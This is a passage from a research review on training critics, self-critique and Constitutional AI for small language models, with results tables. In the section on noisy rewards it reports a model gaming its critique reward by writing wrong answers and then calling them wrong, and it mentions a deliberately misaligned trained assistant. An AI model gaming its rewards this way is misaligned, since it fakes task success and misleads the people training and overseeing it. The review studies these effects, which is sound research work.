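where $p$ is the critic before training. In DPO $Z$ cancels, but Yu and colleagues estimate it from four critiques of the same answer, and then minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The critic can then learn how much better one critique is than another, which a preference pair leaves out.

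The five trained critics had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the students had 7 to 70 billion. The table gives results for the critic that started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. For the last column, people compared revisions made with the trained critic and with the untrained one, on 40 answers per task. The column gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

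| Task | First answer | Revised without a critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic | People's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 6.23 | 6.96 | 7.02 | 7.17 | +32.5 |
| Summarising | 6.52 | 7.46 | 7.60 | 7.74 | +32.5 |
| Question answering | 5.33 | 6.08 | 6.55 | 7.03 | −5.0 |
| Mathematics | 3.73 | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.84 | +40.0 |
| Code | 4.42 | 5.06 | 6.08 | 6.33 | +12.5 |

In conversation and summarising, most of the improvement came from letting the student revise at all. By GPT-4's scores, training the critic helped most in question answering, and this also holds on average over the five critics. Human raters saw no benefit in question answering, with 15 wins and 17 losses, but 40 answers are too few to be conclusive. Tests with an answer key support GPT-4's scores. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, was 59.4% with the untrained critic and 67.7% with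 the trained one.

Training the critic helped with mathematics by every measure. It raised accuracy from 58.1% to 71.0% on GSM8K and from 25.4% to 32.3% on MATH. The gain was small on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where accuracy rose from 39.3% to 41.1%. Judging by GPT-4's scores, an untrained critic already gave the student models useful help with code.

Training can partly make up for a critic's smaller size. Overall, GPT-4 rated answers produced with the trained 8-billion-parameter critic at 6.62, compared with 6.44 for those produced with an untrained LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct critic. The untrained 70-billion-parameter critic still led to better results on math problems with an answer key, with 76.1% on GSM8K and 36.9% on MATH.

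Yu and colleagues also trained critics with DPO on pairs of critiques, which the judge compared directly without looking at any revisions. This training lowered the overall score from 6.33 to 6.07. People liked these critiques nearly as much as those from the main method, but the revisions were clearly worse, apparently because the critiques tended to describe faults thoroughly but were vague about how to fix them.

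The better reward takes a lot of computation, with 320,000 verdicts for each critic (8,000 answers, four critiques per answer, five revisions per critique and two comparisons per revision). Results declined slightly with only two critiques per answer and one revision per critique, and they were about the same when the untrained critic judged the revisions instead of the 72-billion-parameter model.

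### Reasoning models that train on their own critiques

Reasoning models already check their work as they write, often to no effect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tried to improve that checking without a separate critic. The model solves a mathematics problem, then writes a critique of its solution that ends with a final answer. A program keeps the critique only if that answer matches the known one, whether the first solution was right or wrong. The model is then trained to reproduce the kept critiques. The method therefore needs tasks whose answers can be checked.

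The baseline, self-distillation, trains the model on an equal amount of data made of its own correct solutions. Average accuracy over three mathematics tests and one science test was:

- 42.0% at 1.5 billion parameters before training, 41.7% after self-distillation and 42.5% after training on critiques
- 58.5%, 59.1% and 61.7% at 7 billion
- 68.1%, 68.6% and 69.8% at 14 billion

Training on critiques made the models better at solving problems from scratch, even though it included no examples of plain problem-solving. The smallest model gained almost nothing, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it lacks the capacity to use its own critiques. The larger 14-billion-parameter model had less room to improve.

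A stronger critic added little for a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, critiques by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 led to 60.2% accuracy, the same as the model's own critiques. Short critiques from an existing dataset cut accuracy from 55.6% to 44.8%, probably because the model learned to reason less before answering.

Wang and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model correct another model's solutions to the AIME problems. The other model had solved 23.3% of them. The critic's corrections lowered that to 20.0% before it was trained and raised it to 33.3% after training. But the trained critic solves about 60% of the same problems when it works alone, so asking it for the answer would work better than having it correct the other model's solutions.

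### Noisy rewards for critiques

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics samples several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds second-order rollouts, in which the same model writes several critiques of an answer. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a critique with the correct verdict gets 0.7, and both update the model together. The student is again its own critic, but it first goes through a short round of SFT on 1,339 critiques by GPT-5.

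Yang and colleagues compared this with plain reinforcement learning on the same 16,000 questions. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 31.7% to 33.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 40.4% to 43.2% at 3 billion, and from 56.7% to 59.3% at 7 billion. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other families gained 2.7 and 2.2 points. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on critiques alone also taught it to solve problems, but its accuracy reached only 48.3%.

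A correct verdict at the end of a critique is weak evidence that the rest of the critique is sound. A model rarely reaches the right number after a wrong calculation, but it can guess "right" or "wrong" and be correct half the time. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore also rewards many critiques whose reasoning is mistaken. To reduce this noise, Yang and colleagues had the model revise its answer using the critique, and gave an extra reward if the revision was right. Critique-RL also rewards correct revisions, but Yang and colleagues used the reward to check the critique's reasoning. One revision per critique was enough to improve both the answers and the verdicts.

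Unbalanced data did more harm. Early in the 7-billion-parameter model's training, only about 10% of its answers were right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have earned the reward about 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues avoided this by keeping one right and one wrong answer per question. Most of the method's advantage depended on this filter. When they picked answers at random instead, accuracy was 57.3%, only 0.6 points above plain reinforcement learning.

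A model that writes both the answers and the critiques can also game the reward. When Yang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its critiques of answers it kept producing, it seemed to learn to write wrong answers and then call them wrong. Using a fixed set of answers prevented this, and so did rewarding correct answers as well as critiques.

### Four outcomes of a revision

All these methods try to improve the criticism or the judgement behind it. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the student to respond to criticism, and uses no critic model. The student answers a science question, receives a stock comment that challenges the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and answers again. The comment contains no information about the question, so the student has to rely on its own reasoning.

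The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same credit for correcting a wrong answer as for keeping a right one. With ReCrit's weights, fixing a wrong answer earns 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong, and spoiling a right answer reduces the reward by 1.6 points. Changing an answer therefore raises the expected reward only if the change is at least about 1.5 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This is stricter than the condition for review to raise accuracy, which is only that fixes are more likely than spoiled answers.

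Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 students with 4 and 9 billion parameters. On tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, the smaller student's average accuracy after receiving a comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% with training, and the larger student's rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. When training rewarded only the final answer, the larger student scored 45.0%. The accuracy of first answers hardly changed, so a user who takes the first reply gets little benefit.

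ReCrit's headline figures include a final step in which another trained model of the same size reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. Without this step, the 9-billion-parameter student reached 53.0% accuracy and changed right answers to wrong ones on 1.7% of the questions, down from 2.7% before training. With it, that share rose to 4.6%. The complete system is more accurate than the original student but also abandons more right answers, which ReCrit was meant to prevent.

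### Compared with checking the answers alone

On a checkable task, the answer key can train the student directly. A critic that learns its verdicts from the same key can't add information about which answers are right, but it could still help by pointing to where a solution went wrong. Testing this would require giving plain reinforcement learning the computation that the critic uses, for example by sampling more answers or training for longer. None of these studies equalises total computation.

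Xi and colleagues came close to matching the computation used at test time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning on its own answers, and it reached 49.8% on MATH, against 58.4% for a fixed student with a critic trained by their method, Critique-RL. Critique-RL uses an answer, a critique and a revision for each problem, so they also tested the reinforcement-trained student by taking the majority vote among several of its answers. Even with 12 answers, it reached only 56.8%. But they did not match the computation used in training, and their baseline looks weak, because reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy by just 4 points, from 45.7%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, plain reinforcement learning took the same base model from 55.6% to 75.4% on 500 MATH problems. The starting points and training questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable,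 but a critic has less to add when the student is well trained. Xi and colleagues' reasoning student, which solved 84.6% of those 500 problems alone, gained 2 points from the trained critic.

Yang and colleagues have the stronger baseline, but it used the same questions as their method, not the same amount of computation. Their method converges more slowly than plain reinforcement learning, and they describe it as trading computation for performance. Plain reinforcement learning might have gained the same 2 to 3 points with longer training or more answers per question. The gain may still be worth having when checked questions are scarce and computation is plentiful.

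Two further comparisons are no more decisive. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for right answers, a reward based on GPT-4o's score for the quality of its checking, or both. The model scored 42% to 44% on AIME 2024 with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. The difference is one or two problems out of 30, and GPT-4o had to read every solution. Xu and colleagues compared Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that adds written critiques to reinforcement learning, with its plain version. Both used the same optimisation settings, but the critiques were additional. After the stock comment, Critique-GRPO was ahead by 1.2 points with the 4-billion-parameter student and 1.5 with the 9-billion one, but its first answers were slightly worse in both cases.

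Yu and colleagues did not train a student by reinforcement learning on its answers, so for conversation and summarising there is no comparison between training a critic and training the student directly. Such a comparison would train the student on the 72-billion-parameter judge's preferences instead of using them to train a critic.

The case for training a critic is stronger when a check exists but isn't always available. *SWE-Critix* uses unit tests to train a critic that can then judge code without tests. In machine-learning research, checking an idea means running an experiment, which can take far more compute than having a model read the proposal. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter critic to judge such proposals, then used its scores as the only reward for training a student model of the same size. The student kept improving without any experiments during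 its training, most clearly on a graph-generation task. Each score used 16 samples from the critic, a compromise between reliability and compute, so the savings depend on how much compute the experiment would have taken.

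## Does self-critique training make small models safer?

Constitutional AI relies on written principles because harmlessness, unlike mathematics, has no answer key that a critic could learn from. A model criticises its own answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers become training data. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters comply with fewer harmful requests after this kind of training. In most of the experiments, though, a larger model wrote or judged part of the data, so it is hard to tell how much a small model gains from its own critiques.

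### The two stages of Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness only, and which usually complied with harmful requests. One of their examples is a user who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The first stage then runs as follows:

1. The model answers, recommending an app (with an invented name) that will log the user in.
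2. A prompt asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another prompt asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.
4. A pretrained model trains on the user's question paired with the rewritten answer.

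The critique doesn't appear in the training data, so the student learns to give the safe answer straight away. The model can also criticise and rewrite the new answer. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each of 182,831 harmful prompts, or about 731,000 revisions in total. They drew one of 16 principles at random for each round. They also added answers to ordinary requests so that the student would stay helpful.

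The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The student from the first stage writes two answers to the wifi question. One might simply refuse, while the other explains the problem and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A critic model picks between them using a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. These choices train a reward model, which then scores the student's answers during reinforcement learning. People still supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so the method replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

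The critic gives a probability instead of a plain verdict. If it puts the probability that answer A is less harmful at $t$, and $d$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for the pair is

$$-t\log\sigma(d) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. A probability of 0.99 pushes the gap between the scores towards 4.6, and a probability of 0.6 pushes it towards only 0.41. When the critic reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the students learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by forcing the probabilities into the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

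### Recognising harm at different sizes

Bai and colleagues tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could recognise the better of two answers, using 438 pairs that covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy rose with size, and writing out their reasoning helped the larger models considerably. The best results came close to those of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match them. Larger models were also better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. The user in those conversations was usually trying to provoke the model, so the small models may have been confused about whose behaviour to judge.

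Bai and colleagues compared revisions made after a written critique with revisions made directly. The critique led to less harmful revisions in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones, even though large models recognise harm best. Bai and colleagues do not say at what size the advantage disappears. This pattern may be because a large model can already identify what to remove when a prompt asks for a harmless rewrite, while a small model does better if it first writes down what is wrong.

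The critiques by the 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The second revision already called stealing unethical and illegal, but the model's next critique was that the answer should say theft is illegal. Even so, the first revision had removed most of the harm. At this size, the request to rewrite seems to account for most of the improvement, and Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

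### The price in helpfulness

Each further round of revision made the answers less harmful but also less helpful, according to reward models trained on human comparisons. Similarly, after the first stage of training alone, the 52-billion-parameter student was less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only model. It was more harmful and less helpful than a model trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so self-critique alone didn't match human labels even at this size.

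After the second stage, crowdworkers judged the students trained on AI preferences to be clearly less harmful than the human-feedback models, with little loss of helpfulness. But part of this lead comes from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. In this test, they had to prefer a refusal with an explanation over an evasive one. The instructions Bai and colleagues gave when collecting the earlier human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers, so the human-feedback models had learned to give answers that the new test penalised.

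Some student models trained too much on AI preferences became harsh with users, or added stock phrases to most of their answers to harmful prompts, such as assurances that the user is valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help.

### A replication with Llama 3-8B

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025; a different Zhang from the verifier experiments) repeated both stages with a small model, Llama 3-8B. The model first learned to follow instructions from a public set of GPT-4 answers. It then answered harmful questions, criticised and revised its answers, and trained on 10,000 of the revisions with SFT. In the second stage, it answered each question twice, GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer, and the model trained on 5,000 of the resulting pairs with DPO.

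The table compares the model before and after both stages. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the share that gets a harmful answer. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

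Attack success fell by 29 percentage points, or 40.8% in relative terms (the abstract mistakenly attributes this figure to MT-Bench). That is a large improvement for so little data, although the model still gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests. The average MT-Bench score fell by 9.8%, mostly because of lower scores in the second turn.

Some outputs also degenerated into repetition. In one, the model repeatedly offered further help and wished the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The student apparently learned to repeat things at the end of an answer, and then repeated whole sentences. This may also explain part of the loss in the second turn, because the model's input for that turn includes its first answer, with any repetitions.

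Zhang calls the repetition "model collapse", a term for models becoming unusable after training on model-generated text, usually over many rounds. Zhang used only one round of training on revisions, followed by DPO. Zhang doesn't report how many outputs were affected. Zhang proposed having another model, such as GPT-3.5, clean the revisions, but didn't try it. The emoji explanation is plausible, but testing it would mean training the same model again on clean data.

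The paper also reports no scores for the student between the two stages, so the drop in attack success could come from the model's own revisions, GPT-4o's preferences, or both. The second stage was not self-improvement, because the preferences came from GPT-4o, which is far more capable than Llama 3-8B.

### The claim that self-improvement emerges with scale

Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning one that models acquire only once they are large enough. On this account, a small model's revisions are too poor to learn from, and a small model is also more easily misled by noise in its training data. But Zhang ran no larger model. The evidence for the larger size is the work of Bai and colleagues, which differed in much more than size:

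| | Bai and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Revisions | about 731,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary requests mixed into the SFT data | yes | none reported |
| Critic in the second stage | Anthropic's own models | GPT-4o |
| Second-stage training | reinforcement learning | DPO |

The missing ordinary requests could explain some of the lost helpfulness, and the emojis could have caused problems in a model of any size. A proper test would run one recipe on several sizes of the same model, with and without cleaning the data. Nobody has published such a test, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) already cites Zhang's experiment to support the claim that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

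Other experiments on small models suggest that training data matter at least as much as model size. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to take on a character described in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote answers in character, and each small model learned through DPO to prefer those answers to its own. Each small model then trained on 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, all of which it had written. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, and Maiya and colleagues found that they made model collapse less severe, though the paper gives no figures.

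Training on the self-written texts helped the students stay in character. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, out of character, and the trained student had to continue. The score measured how well a classifier could then recognise the intended character, with 1 being perfect. Adding the self-written texts raised it from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. Models of 4 to 8 billion parameters can therefore improve by training on their own writing, at least after a larger model has demonstrated the target behaviour.

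This is a gain in consistency, not safety, and the same method also produced a deliberately misaligned assistant. Maiya and colleagues report little to no loss of general ability, but Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% when it was trained to have a character meant to promote human flourishing, and to 47.4% when trained to have a loving one. Both drops are several times the standard error.

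### Self-critique without training

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested the self-critique step without training the models on their revisions. They first removed the tendency to refuse from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that existing safety training would not hide the effect of the critique. The models then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised their answers and rewrote them. The results show whether a small model can write safer revisions, but not whether it would learn from them.

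The two models based on Llama gave far fewer harmful answers after revision. The better one, a reasoning version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gave no harmful revised answers in several categories of harm. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved much less. They often failed to notice the harm, and some of their critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. The ordinary Llama model usually noticed the harm but often just added a warning and left the harmful content in place. Models also fail in these two ways in mathematics, where they may miss an error or fail to fix it.

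Removing the refusals had also damaged some of the models. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, although it could still pick out harmful behaviour in multiple-choice questions. This damage may explain Qwen's poor critiques, but it can't explain all the results. Gemma still scored 71.8% on the moral test but criticised badly, while the two Llama-based models scored only 59.4% and 56.2% but revised well.

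The experiment used only 15 prompts per category, so a single answer changes a category's rate by almost 7 percentage points. It also didn't control for a difference between the prompts: the revision prompt included an instruction to refuse if the question itself was harmful, and the first prompt did not. Some of the improvement may come from this instruction rather than the critique. The early self-correction experiments had the same problem.

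Qwen's failure doesn't seem typical of the model in its normal state. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes another method that needs no training, in which a model checks its answer for harm several times while writing it. As the number of checks rose from one to eight, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded less and less often.

*Reflect* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of scale because it compares three sizes of one model family: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano. Each model answered with a list of 12 principles in the prompt, then criticised and revised its answers using the same principles. All three followed the principles better after revision, and this improvement can't come from new information in the review because the models already had the principles when they first answered. The smallest model gained the most, which agrees with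 Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques help small models more and is hard to reconcile with the idea that only large models can improve themselves. However, the smallest model may have had more to fix, and OpenAI hasn't published the models' parameter counts.

The choice of principles also matters. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested models with different constitutions on questions of medical ethics. One constitution worked best for eight of ten models on a set of dilemmas. The same constitution lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25, but improved MiMo-7B, a model of about the same size, on every principle. Developers therefore have to test a constitution on the model they plan to use.

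### Small students with larger critics

A developer with access to a larger model can have it write the critiques and revisions. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, did this for Mistral-7B. They took a version trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary answers and 500 answers to harmful prompts, which a 405-billion-parameter model had criticised and revised. They tried four constitutions, based respectively on consequentialism, duty, virtue, and subordination to humans.

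All four made the student safer on a broad set of harmful requests. Students trained only on revised answers about harassment, or only on ones about illegal acts, also became safer in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore become much less harmful by training on a few hundred good revisions. Del Pinal and colleagues note that a test of self-improvement would have to use the same model as critic and student.

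Larger models can also supply safety data for pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a 35-billion-parameter model write short first-person comments, guided by a constitution, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents for student models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining was enough to make the students resist attempts to talk them out of their safety training. But students that saw the comments from the start were better at choosing the less risky action in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than those that saw them only at the end, by about 4 points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger.

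The experiment can't show whether the larger student benefited more because of its size or because it trained on more text. It trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the smaller student trained on 100 billion.

Even smaller students can learn from outside judges. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) trained four student models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on preference pairs made from their own answers. An 8-billion-parameter model scored the answers for safety and a 13-billion-parameter model scored them for helpfulness, while another part of the system kept writing new prompts to expose each student's current weaknesses. The students' safety scores on harmful prompts improved by 41.2% on average. As in the experiment by Chacón Menke and Tan, the researchers had first removed the models' safety training, so the scores started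 unusually low.

The students' helpfulness scores fell by 9.4% on harmful prompts and 4.1% on harmless ones. The drop on harmful prompts is partly due to the scoring, since a model that explains how to do something dangerous can count as helpful. The drop on harmless prompts is a real loss to users with legitimate questions, though an unsurprising one, because Saha and colleagues weighted safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01 in training.

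Developers normally have to decide before training how to balance blocking attacks against answering harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, propose a way to adjust this balance afterwards. They train a small set of additional weights on text that follows a constitution, then scale their effect up or down when the model is in use. A stronger setting blocks more attacks but makes the model less likely to answer harmless requests.

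## When is a stronger model's feedback enough to align a small one?

Mistral-7B became much safer after training on a few hundred answers that a larger model had revised. A larger model can also help by judging answers that other models wrote. In 2023 such judgements seemed to be what turned a small pretrained model into a good chat assistant, but later experiments suggested that they had mostly made up for weak answers used earlier in training. At first, a small model usually gains more from a strong model's answers than from its judgements. Judgements become worthwhile once the small model writes good answers at least some of the time, and they can be especially useful for teaching it what to avoid.

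### Zephyr-7B

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned the pretrained Mistral-7B into a chat model without any human labels. Their version of distilled DPO, in which a stronger model supplies the preferences, has three steps:

1. The student trains with SFT on conversations written by a teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The full dataset, UltraChat, has 1.47 million of them. A student trained on all of it made capitalisation errors and began simple answers with disclaimers about having no personal experiences, even when the question was how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues therefore filtered the data down to about 200,000 conversations.
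2. A critic, GPT-4, scores four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs easier and less varied.
3. The student trains on these pairs with DPO.

The scored answers come from *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason.

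Cui and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement by training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on them. The model chose the human-preferred answer 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, partly because the added data matched three of the four tests. GPT-4's scores therefore contain much but not all of the information in human preferences.

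Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours, not counting the computation GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used to produce the data. The table compares Zephyr with contemporary models. In AlpacaEval, an evaluator compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

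| Model | Parameters | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | Distilled DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| WizardLM | 70B | SFT on a teacher's answers | 7.71 | – | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | undisclosed | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3 | – |

In conversation, Zephyr matched a model ten times its size that was trained on human feedback. It scored lower than that model on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and was much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and code. It also had no safety training. When a user asked for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer. GPT-4 scored both conversation tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours long answers and models trained on its own output.

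They also tested how much each stage contributed, with one pass over the data per stage:

- DPO alone, straight after pretraining, gave 4.76 on MT-Bench and 30.8% on AlpacaEval.
- SFT alone gave 6.64 and 85.7%.
- SFT followed by more SFT on the highest-scored UltraFeedback answers gave 6.19 and 78.5%.
- SFT followed by DPO gave 7.00 and 86.1%.

DPO failed without SFT because the student had not learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. After SFT, DPO improved the student's MT-Bench score, but its gain on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error.

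The extra round of SFT lowered both scores, which seems to show that a student learns more from judgements than from answers when most of the "best" answers come from models weaker than GPT-4. GPT-4 was among the four models for only about 24% of prompts, so this run doesn't show what the student would have learned by imitating GPT-4 alone.

### A stronger teacher instead of a stronger critic

Zephyr's teacher was GPT-3.5 and its critic was GPT-4, so the student had no help from the stronger model until the DPO stage. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it would have done as well with GPT-4 as its teacher and no feedback at all. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and kept only single-turn instructions. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Each base model went through three kinds of training:

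- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the critic
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

The comparison gave feedback a good chance to do well. The feedback runs used only 10% of the prompts for SFT because using more made little difference. Llama 7B did barely better when trained on all the prompts than on a tenth of them. Each preference pair contained one answer by the teacher and one by the student because this worked better than two answers by the student.

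Feedback from GPT-4 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers for every base model except Llama 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat feedback for every base model. For Mistral 7B, feedback raised the win rate by 14.4 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, while SFT on GPT-4's answers raised it by about 20. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

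They then had GPT-4 write the answers for the first 10% as well, so it was both teacher and critic. The feedback now added little or nothing beyond SFT on GPT-4's answers. They concluded that feedback beats SFT by a clear margin only if the base model is strong enough and the critic is more capable than the teacher.

Llama 7B gained little from feedback even when the critic was stronger than its teacher. The model's own answers may have been too poor to make informative pairs. To test this, Sharma and colleagues swapped the pairs of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the win rates, which have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

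| Student | Trained on Llama's pairs | Trained on Mistral's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Mistral led by 23.5 points with either set of pairs, so the limit seems to be what the base model can learn. But the swap may not have changed the pairs much. If they were built in the usual way, half of the answers came from the teacher and stayed the same.

### Why imitation can win

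Sharma and colleagues illustrate the result with a bandit problem, a simplified model in which an agent picks one of several options and receives a reward.

1. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by their true reward. The teacher mostly gives answers around the 80th percentile, and the student gives answers around the 40th.
2. In SFT, the student copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers and ends up near the teacher's level.
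3. In feedback training, the student draws 500,000 pairs of its own answers. A critic that never makes a mistake marks the better one, and a reward model learns from these verdicts.
4. The student's new probability for each answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Feedback improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, even with a perfect critic, because the student rarely writes a very good answer for the critic to choose. If one in 1,000 of the student's answers is excellent, only about 83 of 41,400 answer pairs (90% of the ShareGPT prompts) would contain an excellent answer. A strong teacher could write one for nearly every prompt.

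The student's low starting probability of producing the excellent plan also limits how much it can change. If the plan scores 0.5 higher than everything else, training multiplies the plan's odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148, which raises its probability from 0.1% to only 13%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the probability would reach 96%. But a lower $\beta$ also magnifies any error in the learned reward, and the reward model was trained on few answers of this quality.

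By the same reasoning, feedback can beat SFT on the teacher's answers if some of the student's own answers are better than the teacher's usual ones. The critic can pick out those better answers, while SFT would train the student towards the teacher's average answer.

The bandit explains only part of the experiment, because one answer in each of the experiment's pairs came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the pairs contained plenty of good answers. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 usually preferred its own answer to the small student's. Training on those preferences would then mostly teach the student to write more like GPT-4, which SFT on GPT-4's answers does directly.

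### Limits of the comparison

The critic was also the evaluator, which should have favoured the students trained on its preferences, yet SFT did as well or better. But GPT-4 may also rate students higher when they write like GPT-4, which would help those fine-tuned on its answers. Using Claude as teacher, critic and evaluator doesn't remove this bias, since Claude may rate its own style higher too. Human raters or a model from another family would give a fairer test.

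The main experiments were also offline, with pairs that stayed fixed during training. Sharma and colleagues separately trained Mistral 7B online, using reinforcement learning with a reward model based on GPT-4's verdicts. The best run gained 3.4 points over SFT, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They suspect that limited computation reduced the gain, so this is weak evidence against online training.

Finally, the prompts were single-turn instructions, and the tests measured helpfulness. Judgements serve a different purpose in safety training, where the student must stop giving answers that it already gives readily. *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) compared SFT and DPO on this task with two 7-billion-parameter students. A medium model, Mixtral, answered harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. In each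 pair, the rewrite was the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. GPT-3.5 then labelled every answer safe or unsafe, and Gallego's version of DPO used these labels to correct pairs in which the rewrite was no better. The table gives the average safety score, from 0 to 1.

| Training | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SFT on the rewrites | 0.46 | 0.40 |
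| SFT on filtered rewrites | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DPO on the pairs | 0.94 | 0.86 |
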